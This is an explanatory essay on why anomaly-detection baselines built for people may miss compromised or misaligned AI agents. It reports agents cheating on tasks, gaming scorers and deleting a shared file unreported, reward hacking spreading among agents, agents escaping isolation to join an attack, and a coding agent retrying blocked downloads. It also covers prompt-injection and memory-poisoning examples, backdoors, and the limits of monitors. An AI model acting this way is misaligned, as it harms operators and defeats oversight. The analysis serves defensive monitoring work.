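# Why behavioral baselines built on human variability miss compromised or misaligned software agents

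## How behavioral baselines detect intruders and insiders

A behavioral baseline is a statistical profile of how a person, account or program normally acts. Security teams build baselines from computer logs and flag new activity that departs from them, whether or not it matches a known attack. This practice, called anomaly detection, is meant for cases in which nobody breaks a rule that a computer could check. An intruder may log in with a stolen password, and an insider (an employee or contractor who abuses access that the employer granted) already has a valid one. Both open files that the account is allowed to open, so the only sign of misuse, if there is one, is a change in the account's usual behavior.

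Employers now also give accounts to agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal, such as answering customers' email or fixing code. Some security teams monitor these accounts with the same tools they use for staff. Those tools rest on assumptions about people that are easy to overlook because people so reliably meet them.

### Anderson's report and Denning's model

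The method goes back to *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), which the consultant James P. Anderson wrote for a customer that already had years of accounting records from its machines, kept mainly for billing. Anderson assumed that these records could also show each person's normal use.

Anderson ranked internal threats by how hard they were to detect from the logs. The easiest to detect was the masquerader, who works under somebody else's name and password. The computer can't tell a masquerader from the account's owner, but the masquerader's activity adds to the owner's, so it should show up as use at odd hours, unusual frequency or volume, or access to unfamiliar files. A legitimate user who misuses valid access was harder to detect. Anderson expected this misuse to leave no abnormal pattern in the logs unless the person took a great deal or strayed into files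 outside the job. No statistical test would catch someone who printed Snoopy calendars on the office machine, for example. The clandestine user was the hardest to detect, because this user seizes control of the machine itself and works beneath the level at which it keeps a log.

The approach depended on Anderson's expectation that "individual users establish patterns to their use of a system." A prototype program based on it grouped sessions in which a person had used the same programs and files, compared each new session's length, input and output with earlier ones, and reported the session if any figure was more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. It also reported any combination of files that the person had never used before as a new event.

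Anderson tried a cruder measure on login times. For each of five users, he counted the logins in every hour of two days about twenty days apart, squared the hourly differences and added them up. The users scored 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107. A sensible cutoff would flag the last two, but nothing in the example points to an intruder on either account, and both users may have kept irregular hours. Anderson recognized that the measure is useless for a person who normally logs in at any hour of any day, because "outside normal time" then has no meaning.

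Seven years later, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning turned the idea into a general scheme in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that anyone who exploits a weakness in a system must use the system abnormally, so a detector should look for abnormal use. Each profile measures how a subject (usually a user) uses an object (a file, a program, the login procedure) by counting events, timing the interval between two events, or recording how much of a resource is consumed.

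Denning proposed five statistical models for deciding when a measure is abnormal. The operational model uses a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of failed passwords in a few minutes. The mean-and-standard-deviation model calculates its limits from past values. The multivariate model evaluates measures together, since processor time and volume of output might each be ordinary while the combination is unusual. The Markov model treats each type of event as a state and flags an event that rarely follows the one before it. The time-series model also uses the time between events, and flags an event that is improbable at the time it occurs.

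### The standard-deviation test, worked through

The mean-and-standard-deviation model is the easiest to follow, and current tools still run versions of it. Take a clerk who opened 36, 60, 28, 40 and 36 files on the five days of one week. The mean is 40. For the standard deviation, subtract the mean from each day's count, square the differences and add them (576), divide by one less than the number of days (144), and take the square root, which is 12. A real tool would use a longer history, but the sum is the same. Any new day's count then gets a score:

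score = (new count − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The next Monday the clerk opens 200 files. The score is (200 − 40) ÷ 12, or 13.3 standard deviations.

Whether that triggers an alert depends on the threshold. Anderson's threshold of 2.58 standard deviations would flag this clerk on any day with more than 70 files or fewer than 10. He placed such values "in the five percent range", but if the counts follow a bell curve, the right figure is one percent. Denning did not set a threshold. She relied on Chebyshev's inequality, which states that at most 1/d² of the values in a distribution of any shape can lie more than d standard deviations from the mean. At four standard deviations, that is at most 6.25 percent of days, and at 13.3 it is at most one day in 178. If the clerk's counts followed a bell curve, the chance of a day 13.3 standard deviations from the mean would be less than one in 10^39.

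The gap between those last two figures is a reason for caution, because nobody knows the true shape of the clerk's distribution, and a short history of ordinary days leaves out the rare heavy ones, such as an audit or an office move. A score of 13.3 shows that Monday was unlike the previous week, but it is not evidence of theft until somebody finds out what the files were for.

Denning liked the test because nobody has to decide in advance what is normal. Each person's limits come from their own data. But more variable behavior produces wider limits. If the clerk had the same mean but a standard deviation of 80, the 200-file day would score 2.0 and pass. A patient thief can also stay inside the clerk's original limits by taking ten extra files a day for sixteen working days. That adds up to the same 160 extra files, but each otherwise average day scores only 0.8.

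A tool that updates its baseline with new data can also come to accept theft as normal. Suppose nobody investigates the theft on the 200-file Monday, and the tool adds that day to the clerk's history. The mean rises to 67 and the standard deviation to 66, so a second theft of 200 files in a day scores only 2.0.

### What later tools added

Commercial products that keep baselines for people, accounts and machines are called user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA). Microsoft's security monitoring product, Sentinel, profiles users, computers, network addresses and applications, according to *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*. Microsoft says Sentinel compares each with its own past, its peers and the whole organization, using baselines built from ten days to six months of history. The signals Microsoft lists are often yes-or-no facts, such as a first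 login from a country, an uncommon internet provider, an unusual action or an abnormal volume of data.

A login at three in the morning is not suspicious in itself. It is odd for an office worker, who normally sleeps at night, but routine for a nurse on the late shift. Much of what a detection tool learns about people is when they are inactive. Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, trained a neural network separately on whether a person was active in a given stretch of time and on how active they were. The network caught short attacks mainly from whether there was any activity at all. The amount of activity helped only when attacks lasted longer.

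Location and device are useful signals because a person has one body and usually one or two machines. If an account logs in from Lisbon and an hour later from Singapore, either somebody has rerouted the connection or two people are using the same password. Typing rhythm, the pattern of delays between keystrokes, depends on motor habits that differ from person to person. Researchers at RAND published preliminary results on recognizing people by keystroke timing in May 1980, within months of Anderson's report. Data volume varies with a person's job, as in the clerk's case.

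Comparing a person with a peer group, meaning people who do similar work, can show that a change in their behavior is shared, which their own history cannot. When everyone in the accounts department opens 200 files in the last week of the financial year, each person's activity is normal for the group even though it is unusual compared with their previous months. The comparison works only as long as people in the group behave more like each other than like the rest of the company.

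Behavioral baselines work only if people differ enough from one another for a tool to tell them apart, and if each person is consistent enough for a change to stand out. If every clerk logged in at nine from the same kind of machine and opened 40 files, an intruder who did the same using a stolen account would fit the profile perfectly. A tool would also have no useful baseline for employees who worked random hours in random places.

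A small study suggests that most people meet both conditions. *Online Binary Models are Promising for Distinguishing Temporally Consistent Computer Usage Profiles* (Giovanini, Ceschin and colleagues, 2021) describes installing logging software on the personal computers of volunteers, mostly university students, and obtaining eight full weeks of data from 31 of them. Of these, 83.9 percent repeated their computer habits on a daily cycle, though days off and the pandemic caused some disorder. The profiles were also close to unique, and the best classifier told users apart with an F-score, a combined measure of missed and mistaken identifications, of 99.90 percent.

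That second number probably overstates how much the people themselves differed. Of the features that best separated the volunteers, 95.69 percent came from network activity, and each volunteer used a different computer, so some of the difference may come from the machines and their software. Still, the study supports both assumptions for ordinary users in ordinary conditions, and few studies have tested them so directly.

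### How well it worked on people

A detector's detection rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises both rates, so neither is a good measure of performance by itself.

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) made a careful early measurement of the two together in *Computer Intrusion*. They recorded the first 15,000 commands that each of about 70 people gave to a Unix system, keeping the command names but, for privacy, not the files the commands acted on. Fifty people served as targets. To simulate masqueraders, the experimenters spliced stretches of the other twenty people's commands into the targets' records.

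Each record came in blocks of 100 commands. The first 50 blocks were clean and served to build the profile. In each of the next 100 blocks, a masquerader had a 1 percent chance of appearing and, once present, an 80 percent chance of staying for another block. The researchers who ran the detection methods did not know how many masqueraders there were or where they appeared. There were 40 masquerades, which made up just under 5 percent of the data, and 21 of the 50 targets had none.

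The simplest of the six methods tested, called uniqueness, raised a block's score for every command the account's owner had never used, and raised it more if few other people used the command. It relied on differences in which commands people use, and almost half of the commands in the clean data had exactly one user. The Bayes one-step Markov method used Denning's idea of transitions and tested whether each command followed the previous one about as often as it had in the past.

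| Method | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes one-step Markov | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | 3.2% | 49.3% |
| IPAM (predicts the next command) | 2.7% | 41.1% |
| Uniqueness | 1.4% | 39.4% |
| Sequence-match | 3.7% | 36.8% |
| Compression | 5.0% | 34.2% |

The rates are per block of 100 commands. Four of the methods were meant to have a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but all four exceeded it. When Schonlau and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to bring every method to 1 percent, even the best missed about 70 percent of the contaminated blocks. At that setting, most methods had detected between 40 and 50 percent of the intrusions after about ten blocks.

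In one masquerade, detection depended on whether a method tracked the order of commands. The intruder on the account of "user 9" repeatedly ran three commands that the real user 9 had also used, so Uniqueness did not flag the intruder. The methods that track transitions between commands did, because user 9 had never run those commands in that order. More often, the four methods compared most closely either all detected a masquerader or all missed one, which suggests that some intruders happen to resemble their victims and are very hard to detect with any statistic of this kind.

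The test was deliberately hard. Real intruders probably behave more strangely than a colleague doing normal work, and real tools record far more than command names. Schonlau and colleagues concluded that the methods worked surprisingly well on so little information, but that none could sensibly be the only defense. Both conclusions seem right. Two of the methods also did better when the researchers stopped updating the profiles with new data, which is evidence for the problem of the clerk's second Monday.

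Insiders are harder to study than masqueraders because employers are reluctant to publish staff logs, especially records of theft. Most research therefore relies on the synthetic CERT insider-threat dataset, which *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a proposal for a newer benchmark, calls canonical. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain how they and their colleagues generated it for a program of DARPA, the US defense research agency. Software simulated an organization whose employees had friends, interests, personalities and varying job satisfaction, and produced the logs such people would leave. Counterintelligence experts helped devise the crimes. In one, after layoffs remove much of a team, a remaining member becomes bitter and less punctual, then uploads company documents to Dropbox.

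Release 4.2, a popular version, covers 1,000 employees over 17 months. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) counts 70 malicious employees and 7,323 malicious actions.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran several detectors on this release. The one closest to a UEBA product kept a baseline for each person and device. It raised an alert when it saw a new pairing, such as a person and a device they hadn't used before, or a volume far from the mean. After 30 days of learning, it caught 62 of the 70 insiders (89 percent) but raised 291 false alarms a day in a company of 1,000. When limited to ten false alarms a day, it caught 37 insiders (53 percent). A variant that combined weak signals about the same person before alerting caught 46 percent with 1.5 false alarms a day.

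Those results are respectable, but the simulation may have improved them. Glasser and Lindauer describe the parameters that governed the simulated employees as "largely ad hoc," and the data were far cleaner than the real logs the DARPA program later used. They warn that such data can confirm that a tool finds planted anomalies, but not that real thieves produce those anomalies.

Canale also tried the same detectors on real records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering 58 days of logins (1.05 billion events). The records included 169 traceable intrusions by a red team (security staff who play the attacker). The per-person baselines caught 37 percent of the intrusions but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they caught none.

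Canale explains that the red team's logins looked like the millions of legitimate logins in which someone uses a machine for the first time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to baselines because the Los Alamos data contain only one kind of log, with no record of web use, email or files. But people at a large laboratory constantly do new things, and the simulated office data seem to understate how often. Because real attacks are rare, false alarms are an even greater burden.

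### Agents in the place of people

Current products build baselines for software as well as people, so an agent's account can go into the same system as a clerk's. Microsoft says, for example, that Sentinel's baselines for Amazon's cloud service cover both human and non-human identities. Researchers have profiled programs since the 1990s, but in 2013 Glasser and Lindauer could still write that insider threats are "about the actions of humans and not machines."

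Baselines for software agents use slightly different data. An agent acts through tool calls, each a single action through an outside program, such as reading a file or sending an email. A trace is the ordered record of the tool calls in one run, and it includes the agent's reasoning if the operator logs it. An agent's baseline is a profile of its traces that describes which tools it calls, how often, in what order and on how much data.

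Agents also go wrong in their own ways. An outsider steers a compromised agent through stolen credentials, altered components or planted instructions. In prompt injection, the outsider plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, if an agent does the clerk's job, a supplier's invoice could contain an instruction in white text to forward the month's bank details to a certain address. A misaligned agent pursues a goal that its operators did not intend, even without an outsider's influence, perhaps because its training rewarded the wrong thing.

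An outsider who steals an agent's credentials and uses them from another machine is a masquerader in Anderson's sense, and a new location or an unfamiliar program may reveal the theft. But the agent that obeys the invoice and a misaligned agent both work from their usual machines, under their own names, with tools they have permission to use. In Anderson's ranking, both belong with legitimate users who misuse valid access, whose logs he expected to look normal.

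## The view that consistent agents look normal whatever goal they serve

Some security vendors argue that an agent under an attacker's control looks the same to a monitoring tool as one that is working properly. *Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026*, an undated article by Stellar Cyber, which sells security monitoring, argues that existing tools look for anomalies in human behavior, so an agent that runs code flawlessly 10,000 times in a row looks normal to them even if it is carrying out an attacker's wishes. The Nexus Guard quotes this remark in *Your SIEM Cannot See Your AI Agents. Attackers Know This* (a SIEM is a product that collects an organization's security logs in one place). The article adds that monitoring tools compare activity with human login times, locations and typing patterns, whereas an agent runs with "perfect consistency" whoever controls it.

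Neither article reports a test that ran an agent 10,000 times and gave the logs to a monitoring product. Stellar Cyber is also careless with dates. A copy of its article stored on September 1, 2026 cites research from October, November and December of that year. Neither company sticks to the remark. Stellar Cyber expects a monitoring product to notice at once if an agent that normally checks inventory starts deleting database tables. The Nexus Guard sells software that compares each agent's behavior with its own history.

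Taken literally, the remark gets the statistics backwards. An agent that did the same thing 10,000 times would have a standard deviation near zero, so even a small change would give it a very high anomaly score. Consistency should therefore make an agent easier to monitor than a person.

A baseline records only some features of an agent's activity. A better version of the claim is that if an agent can serve a bad goal without changing those features, its activity will match the baseline however narrow the limits are.

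### A redirected email

Suppose an agent answers customers' email and sends an average of 50 messages a day, with a standard deviation of 2. One day it sends 50 messages, but a planted instruction makes it send one of them to an attacker instead of a customer. The standard-deviation test gives that day a score of (50 − 50) ÷ 2 = 0. The next week the company asks the agent to send appointment reminders as well, and the daily count rises to 60. The score is then (60 − 50) ÷ 2 = 5, which sets off an alert at any usual threshold.

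The harmless day scores high because the agent's daily email count varies so little. For a person with the same mean and a standard deviation of 12, a day with 60 emails would score only 0.8. The security team could raise the agent's threshold above 5 to let the reminders through, but then an attacker could take ten extra emails a day without triggering an alert. Even at Anderson's threshold of 2.58, five extra emails would pass.

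If the tool recorded the recipients as well as the count, it might catch the redirected email. So the claim depends on which features carry information about an agent's goal, and on whether the tool has sound examples of normal behavior to compare them with. There are five reasons to doubt that the features carry this information or that the tool has sound examples.

### Hours, places and typing

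The features that work best on people mostly depend on their having bodies and daily routines. A schedule or an incoming message starts an agent, so a run at three in the morning is no more suspicious than one at noon. The agent may run in a data center far from the office, and its operator may move it to another during the day, which would look like impossible travel if a person did it. It has no typing rhythm, because it passes whole blocks of text to other programs.

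A feature that doesn't depend on an agent's goal can't help detect a bad goal. It can still raise false alarms if it varies for other reasons, so keeping it in the baseline does some harm. Losing these features also makes detection harder. The network that Beadles and Cain trained relied mainly on whether a person was active to catch short attacks, and that signal is mostly gone for an agent that answers email around the clock, because it is nearly always active.

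Location can still expose stolen credentials, but if an agent misbehaves on its usual machine, its tool calls are the only evidence a baseline can use.

### The same tools for another purpose

A hijacked agent can often do what the attacker wants with the tool calls it would have made anyway. Stellar Cyber gives a hypothetical example in which an attacker files a support ticket asking an agent to remember that invoices from a certain account go to a new payment address. The agent saves the instruction, and when a real invoice arrives from that account three weeks later, it pays the attacker. The log contains one invoice and one payment of the usual size, made with the usual tool.

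*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and treats this as a general property of attacks on agents: authorized actions that are harmless alone combine to cause harm. In one example, an agent retrieves a document during a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and alters its behavior weeks later in an unrelated session, "with no detectable anomaly at either the injection or exploitation point."

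Chu offers no measurement to support that last phrase. The survey reports that one published attack, MINJA, planted false memories in 98.2 percent of attempts using only ordinary queries. But that figure covers only the planting, and a monitoring tool might still have detected what the agents did afterwards.

How easy an attack is to detect also depends on what the attacker wants. A single diverted payment or leaked password fits within an agent's ordinary daily activity, but bulk theft doesn't. Stellar Cyber describes an attacker who tricked a bank-reconciliation agent at an unnamed company into exporting 45,000 customer records. If the agent normally handled a few hundred records at a time, a simple record count would have flagged the export. The attacker could have avoided this by taking a few extra records a day, but the theft would have taken much longer.

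Harmless agents don't always look normal either. The security company Sophos describes a case in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official website. The agent first used certutil, a Windows utility for managing certificates that attackers often use to download malware, and a security rule blocked the attempt. It tried several variations over about ten minutes, which the rule also blocked, and then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows utility that attackers often use this way, which a second rule blocked. These were fixed rules, so the case can't show how a learned baseline would have scored the agent. But it shows a real agent doing what the appointment reminders example describes, which is pursuing a harmless goal in a way that looks like an attack.

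### No clean period to learn from

A tool can learn normal behavior only from a period in which behavior was normal. Schonlau and colleagues designed their experiment to include such a period. A company that buys an agent cannot be sure of having one, because the agent may have been misaligned before it was deployed. In that case, the baseline includes the agent's misbehavior along with its work.

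Recent tests suggest how much misbehavior that could be. In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

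Across the 20 models, the rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Suppose a baseline tool had far better data than any real one, with a feature that equals 1 in every run with cheating and 0 in every other run. The tool calculates the mean and standard deviation of this feature from the agent's own history. If the agent cheats in a share p of its runs, the mean is p and the standard deviation is the square root of p × (1 − p).

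| Model | Cheating rate | Score of a run with cheating | Score of an honest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 11.1 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 3.4 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.8 | −1.3 |

At a threshold of 2.58, the tool flags cheating by the first three models and misses it in the rest. It stops flagging cheating when the cheating rate exceeds about 13 percent. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, an honest run is farther from the mean than a run with cheating. Although the tool has perfect information about every run, it fails because it treats whatever is frequent as normal.

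Cheating at low rates can also go undetected if the tool flags an event only the first time it occurs, as many products do. If an agent cheats in 0.8 percent of its runs, independently and always in the same way, there is about a 98 percent chance that it cheats at least once during a learning period of 500 runs. The tool then records that kind of cheating as a known event and never flags it.

These calculations take the published rates at face value, but the rates have limitations. Their uncertainty ranges are wide. Faisal gives 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, though the tool would flag that model's cheating at any rate in that range. Gray Swan chose its scenarios to measure cheating, and an agent doing routine office work may have fewer opportunities to cheat. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide the fact that an agent cheats almost every time in some and never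 in others.

To remove the bad runs before building the baseline, a company would first have to find them, which is the problem the baseline was meant to solve. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied models that cheated in its tests without being prompted to. It used a second language model to read each run's reasoning and actions and label the cheating. AISI refined this monitor several times but still treats the counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. A baseline built from runs in which such a monitor found no cheating would be cleaner, but it would still contain the cheating that was hardest to recognize.

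### Peers that are copies of one model

When an agent's own history is unreliable, a UEBA tool can compare the agent with its peers instead. This helps with people because colleagues rarely become dishonest at the same time. But agents that run on the same model share any flaws left by its training. If one copy cheats when a test is too hard, the others probably do too, so each looks normal compared with its peers.

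Agents can also learn to misbehave from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

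Suppose a peer group consisted entirely of agents that had seen a cheat accepted. Calculated as in the table above, a run with cheating would score 0.3 against the group and an honest run would score −4.0. A tool that flags both unusually high and unusually low scores would report the honest agents.

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to share a message board, and a majority of them, 700, joined the attack.

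Peer comparison is still somewhat useful when the cause is local. If only one agent in a hundred reads the invoice with the hidden instruction, the other ninety-nine are a sound reference. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated but only 2 percent of the others did. While cheating is still confined to a few neighborhoods, comparing each agent with the whole network could reveal it, but comparing each agent with its nearest neighbors, the ones most likely to be on its team, would hide it.

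### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that somebody plants in a model, for example by tampering with its training data. It appears only when the model meets a trigger, such as a certain phrase or date. Until then the model works as it should, so a baseline built from its activity is accurate but contains no information about what the model will do when it meets the trigger.

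Observing an agent for longer doesn't help detect a backdoor, because the attacker chose a trigger the agent was unlikely to meet by accident. A year of good behavior is good evidence only of how the agent handles the inputs it has met. Chu describes backdoors as a growing subject of research. One benchmark in the survey, BackdoorLLM, covers eight ways of planting them, including one that takes over a model's written reasoning. Another attack, NeuroStrike, targets individual neurons and survives later safety training.

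The false memory about invoices also lies dormant for weeks, but the attacker plants it after the agent has started work. In principle, a security team could compare the agent's stored memories from before and after the ticket. A backdoor in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may have been there before the company installed the agent, and the company has no earlier version of the model for comparison.

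When the trigger comes, the agent may do something conspicuous, such as deleting files it has never touched. A clean baseline may make that action very easy to detect. But the baseline won't help if the backdoor needs only one action to do its damage, or if the action looks like all the others.

### A limit on every detector

Several of these problems have a common mathematical form. Let x stand for one possible record of an agent's day, containing only the features the tool collects. Write P(x) for the probability of that record on a harmless day and Q(x) for its probability on a harmful one. The total variation distance between the two is half the sum of the differences over all possible records:

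TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

It equals 0 when harmful and harmless days produce the same records equally often, and 1 when no record can come from both. For any detector that uses only these records,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

The proof starts with a detector that flags a fixed set of records. Its detection rate is the sum of Q(x) over that set and its false alarm rate is the sum of P(x), so the difference between the two rates is the sum of Q(x) − P(x). That difference is largest when the detector flags exactly those records for which Q(x) is greater than P(x). Since P and Q each add up to 1, the total amount by which Q exceeds P on those records equals the total amount by which P exceeds Q on the rest. Each amount is therefore equal to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)| over all records. A detector that flags some records at random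 can't exceed this limit, because its results are an average of the results of detectors that obey it.

If the distance is 0.3, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1 percent can catch at most 31 percent of harmful days. If the distance is zero, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, so the detector does no better than picking days at random. Chu states a theorem about this extreme case: a control that monitors one layer of an agent's design has no power to detect an attack confined to another. Real attacks may leave traces in several layers, so the general limit is more useful.

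When the tool records only the daily count, the distance for the redirected email is zero. Suppose the tool also records whether the agent wrote to a new address that day. If this happens on 20 percent of harmless days and the attacker's address is always new, the distance rises to 0.8. A detector that flags every day with a new address reaches the limit, with a detection rate of 100 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent.

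Suppose the tool also records whether the agent emails bank details to a new address, and the agent does this on 1 percent of harmless days and on every day the attacker strikes. The distance is now 0.99. An attacker can bring it back to zero by taking over the mailbox of a supplier that already receives bank details from the agent every day.

Adding features can never lower the limit, because a detector can ignore them. But it can make an actual baseline worse, because each new feature must be estimated from the same short history and gives a harmless day another chance to look odd.

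Longer observation can also raise the limit, as long as each day carries some information. Suppose the attacker makes the agent send one extra email every day, which raises the mean from 50 to 51 and leaves the standard deviation at 2. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve and the days are independent, the distance is 0.20 for a single day, 0.57 for ten days together and 0.83 for thirty. At thirty days, a detector that flags an average above 50.5 would catch about 91 percent of such agents, with a false alarm rate of 9 percent. The agent's consistency helps the defender here, because for a person with a standard deviation of 12, the distance for a single day would be only 0.03.

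Collecting thirty days of evidence does not help against an attacker who needs only one email. If the distance between compromised and normal behavior is zero on each day, and the days are independent, the distance over a whole year is also zero. This is the case for a dormant backdoor until its trigger arrives.

The limit applies to the best possible detector, one designed with full knowledge of both P and Q. A behavioral baseline has only an estimate of P, so it will usually do worse. The cheating agents are the clearest example. The imaginary tool's feature separated cheating from honesty perfectly, so the distance was 1, but the baseline still failed because its definition of normal behavior included the cheating. Flagging every run with a value of 1 would have caught all the cheating.

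The claim that bad goals are invisible combines two claims. One is that the recorded features barely differ between harmless and harmful activity, and the other is that the baseline has learned from bad examples. Better logs can help with the first problem but not the second.

### The behavioral-twin experiment

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines how to find unapproved AI agents on Windows computers. Shadow AI is AI software that employees use without their employer's approval. The paper divides what a computer can observe about a program into behavior, such as which processes it starts and when it connects to the internet, and identity, such as the name of its publisher or of the online service it contacts. Two programs are behavioral twins if they behave the same but have different identities. A detector that uses only behavior must give both the same verdict, so if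 only one is an agent, the detector gets one of them wrong. Canale and Soulis built such a pair and tested detectors on it.

The experiment used twelve synthetic agents. Most kept a connection open to a real AI service, contacted it every five seconds with an invalid key, and sent a harmless command to the computer each time. No language model was involved. Three of these agents each had a twin that ran the same script but contacted an ordinary service, such as a public index of Python packages, instead of the AI service. The experiment also included six other harmless workloads, mostly routine programming tasks. Everything ran five times on one laptop.

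Two of the detectors were simple behavioral rules. The first flagged certain kinds of programs, such as Python scripts, if they had an encrypted internet connection and were also running commands. The second applied the same test to every kind of program. The first rule caught nine of the twelve agents, and the second caught ten. Both also flagged all three twins in every run, along with one of the routine programming tasks.

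Canale and Soulis compared them with their own program, Agent Detector, which also checks what service a program is contacting. It flagged none of the nine harmless workloads and caught all twelve agents in most runs, though two of them in only three runs out of five. They had changed the program after seeing earlier results, but the twins weren't among the cases that prompted the changes.

The experiment confirms that adding the right feature can take a detector from useless to nearly perfect on the same pair of programs. It gives less support to the broader idea that behavior is uninformative, because Canale and Soulis built the twins to be identical. They point out that a richer record might separate real agents from real scripts. For example, a language model sends its answer in a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to act just after the stream ends. They left testing such features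 to later work.

The experiment tested whether agents can be distinguished from scripts, and none of its agents had a bad goal. Agent Detector identifies agents by the name of the service they contact, which works because an agent has to contact a language model and a script doesn't. A hijacked agent has no comparable marker, since it contacts the same model from the same account as it did before it was hijacked.

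The synthetic agents were also regular by design. Only one of the twelve imitated the stop-and-start pattern that Canale and Soulis say is common in real agents, and it was one of the two that Agent Detector sometimes missed. The vendors' remark likewise assumes that an agent runs the same way 10,000 times, but a real agent may vary from one run to the next.

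## The view that agents vary too much to have a baseline

Other security specialists hold nearly the opposite view, that agents behave too erratically for a baseline to describe them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes guidance on cloud computing, argued this in an April 2026 paper. Building a baseline takes weeks of history, but a single running copy of an agent may exist for only minutes or hours. The same prompt can lead to different tool calls from one run to the next. An agent may also start subagents, helper agents that take over part of a job and shut down when it is done.

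Some vendors hold both views. Willbanks (2026) writes in *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise*, a post for the security company Exabeam, that a risky agent's behavior "looks normal" and that agent activity is "highly variable." Both claims can be true if they refer to different features of the activity.

### Identities that last for minutes

A security tool attaches each baseline to an identity, such as a user account. A clerk may keep the same account for years, but an agent may get a new identity for every job. The standard-deviation test divides by one less than the number of observations, so it would divide by zero for an identity that does one job and disappears. Rules that flag first-time events don't help either, because they would flag everything a new identity does.

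Agents that run only briefly are also harder to investigate. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), the security chief of a software company gives the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it, especially if another agent created that agent for a single task.

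But an agent can be short-lived without behaving variably. If a company starts a thousand copies of an agent every day and each does exactly the same thing, the records are scattered but the behavior is regular, so the tool could pool the records in one profile for the whole deployment. Pooling would not help if the copies behaved differently when given the same job.

### Where the variation comes from

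A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely one.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents five times on each of 20 questions at several temperatures. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions every time. At 0.7, they averaged 1.7 and 2.2 different sequences per question. Gemini had at first repeated itself in more than 99 percent of runs even at 0.7, because the service didn't fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. A security team unaware of these settings could have judged the same model either completely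 regular or quite erratic.

A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical runs. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Later tokens depend on all the earlier ones, so small differences can grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. For one agent, two runs on the same task typically first differed at the fifth token at the normal temperature and at the 56th at zero.

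In one example, an agent at temperature zero had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs had identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check." Both ran the same search command, but the first searched one file and the second searched a whole directory. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

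Changes in an agent's surroundings also affect how consistently it completes tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.2 percent of tasks in all three attempts when the desktop stayed the same, but 55.7 percent when two of the three attempts used desktops with cosmetic changes.

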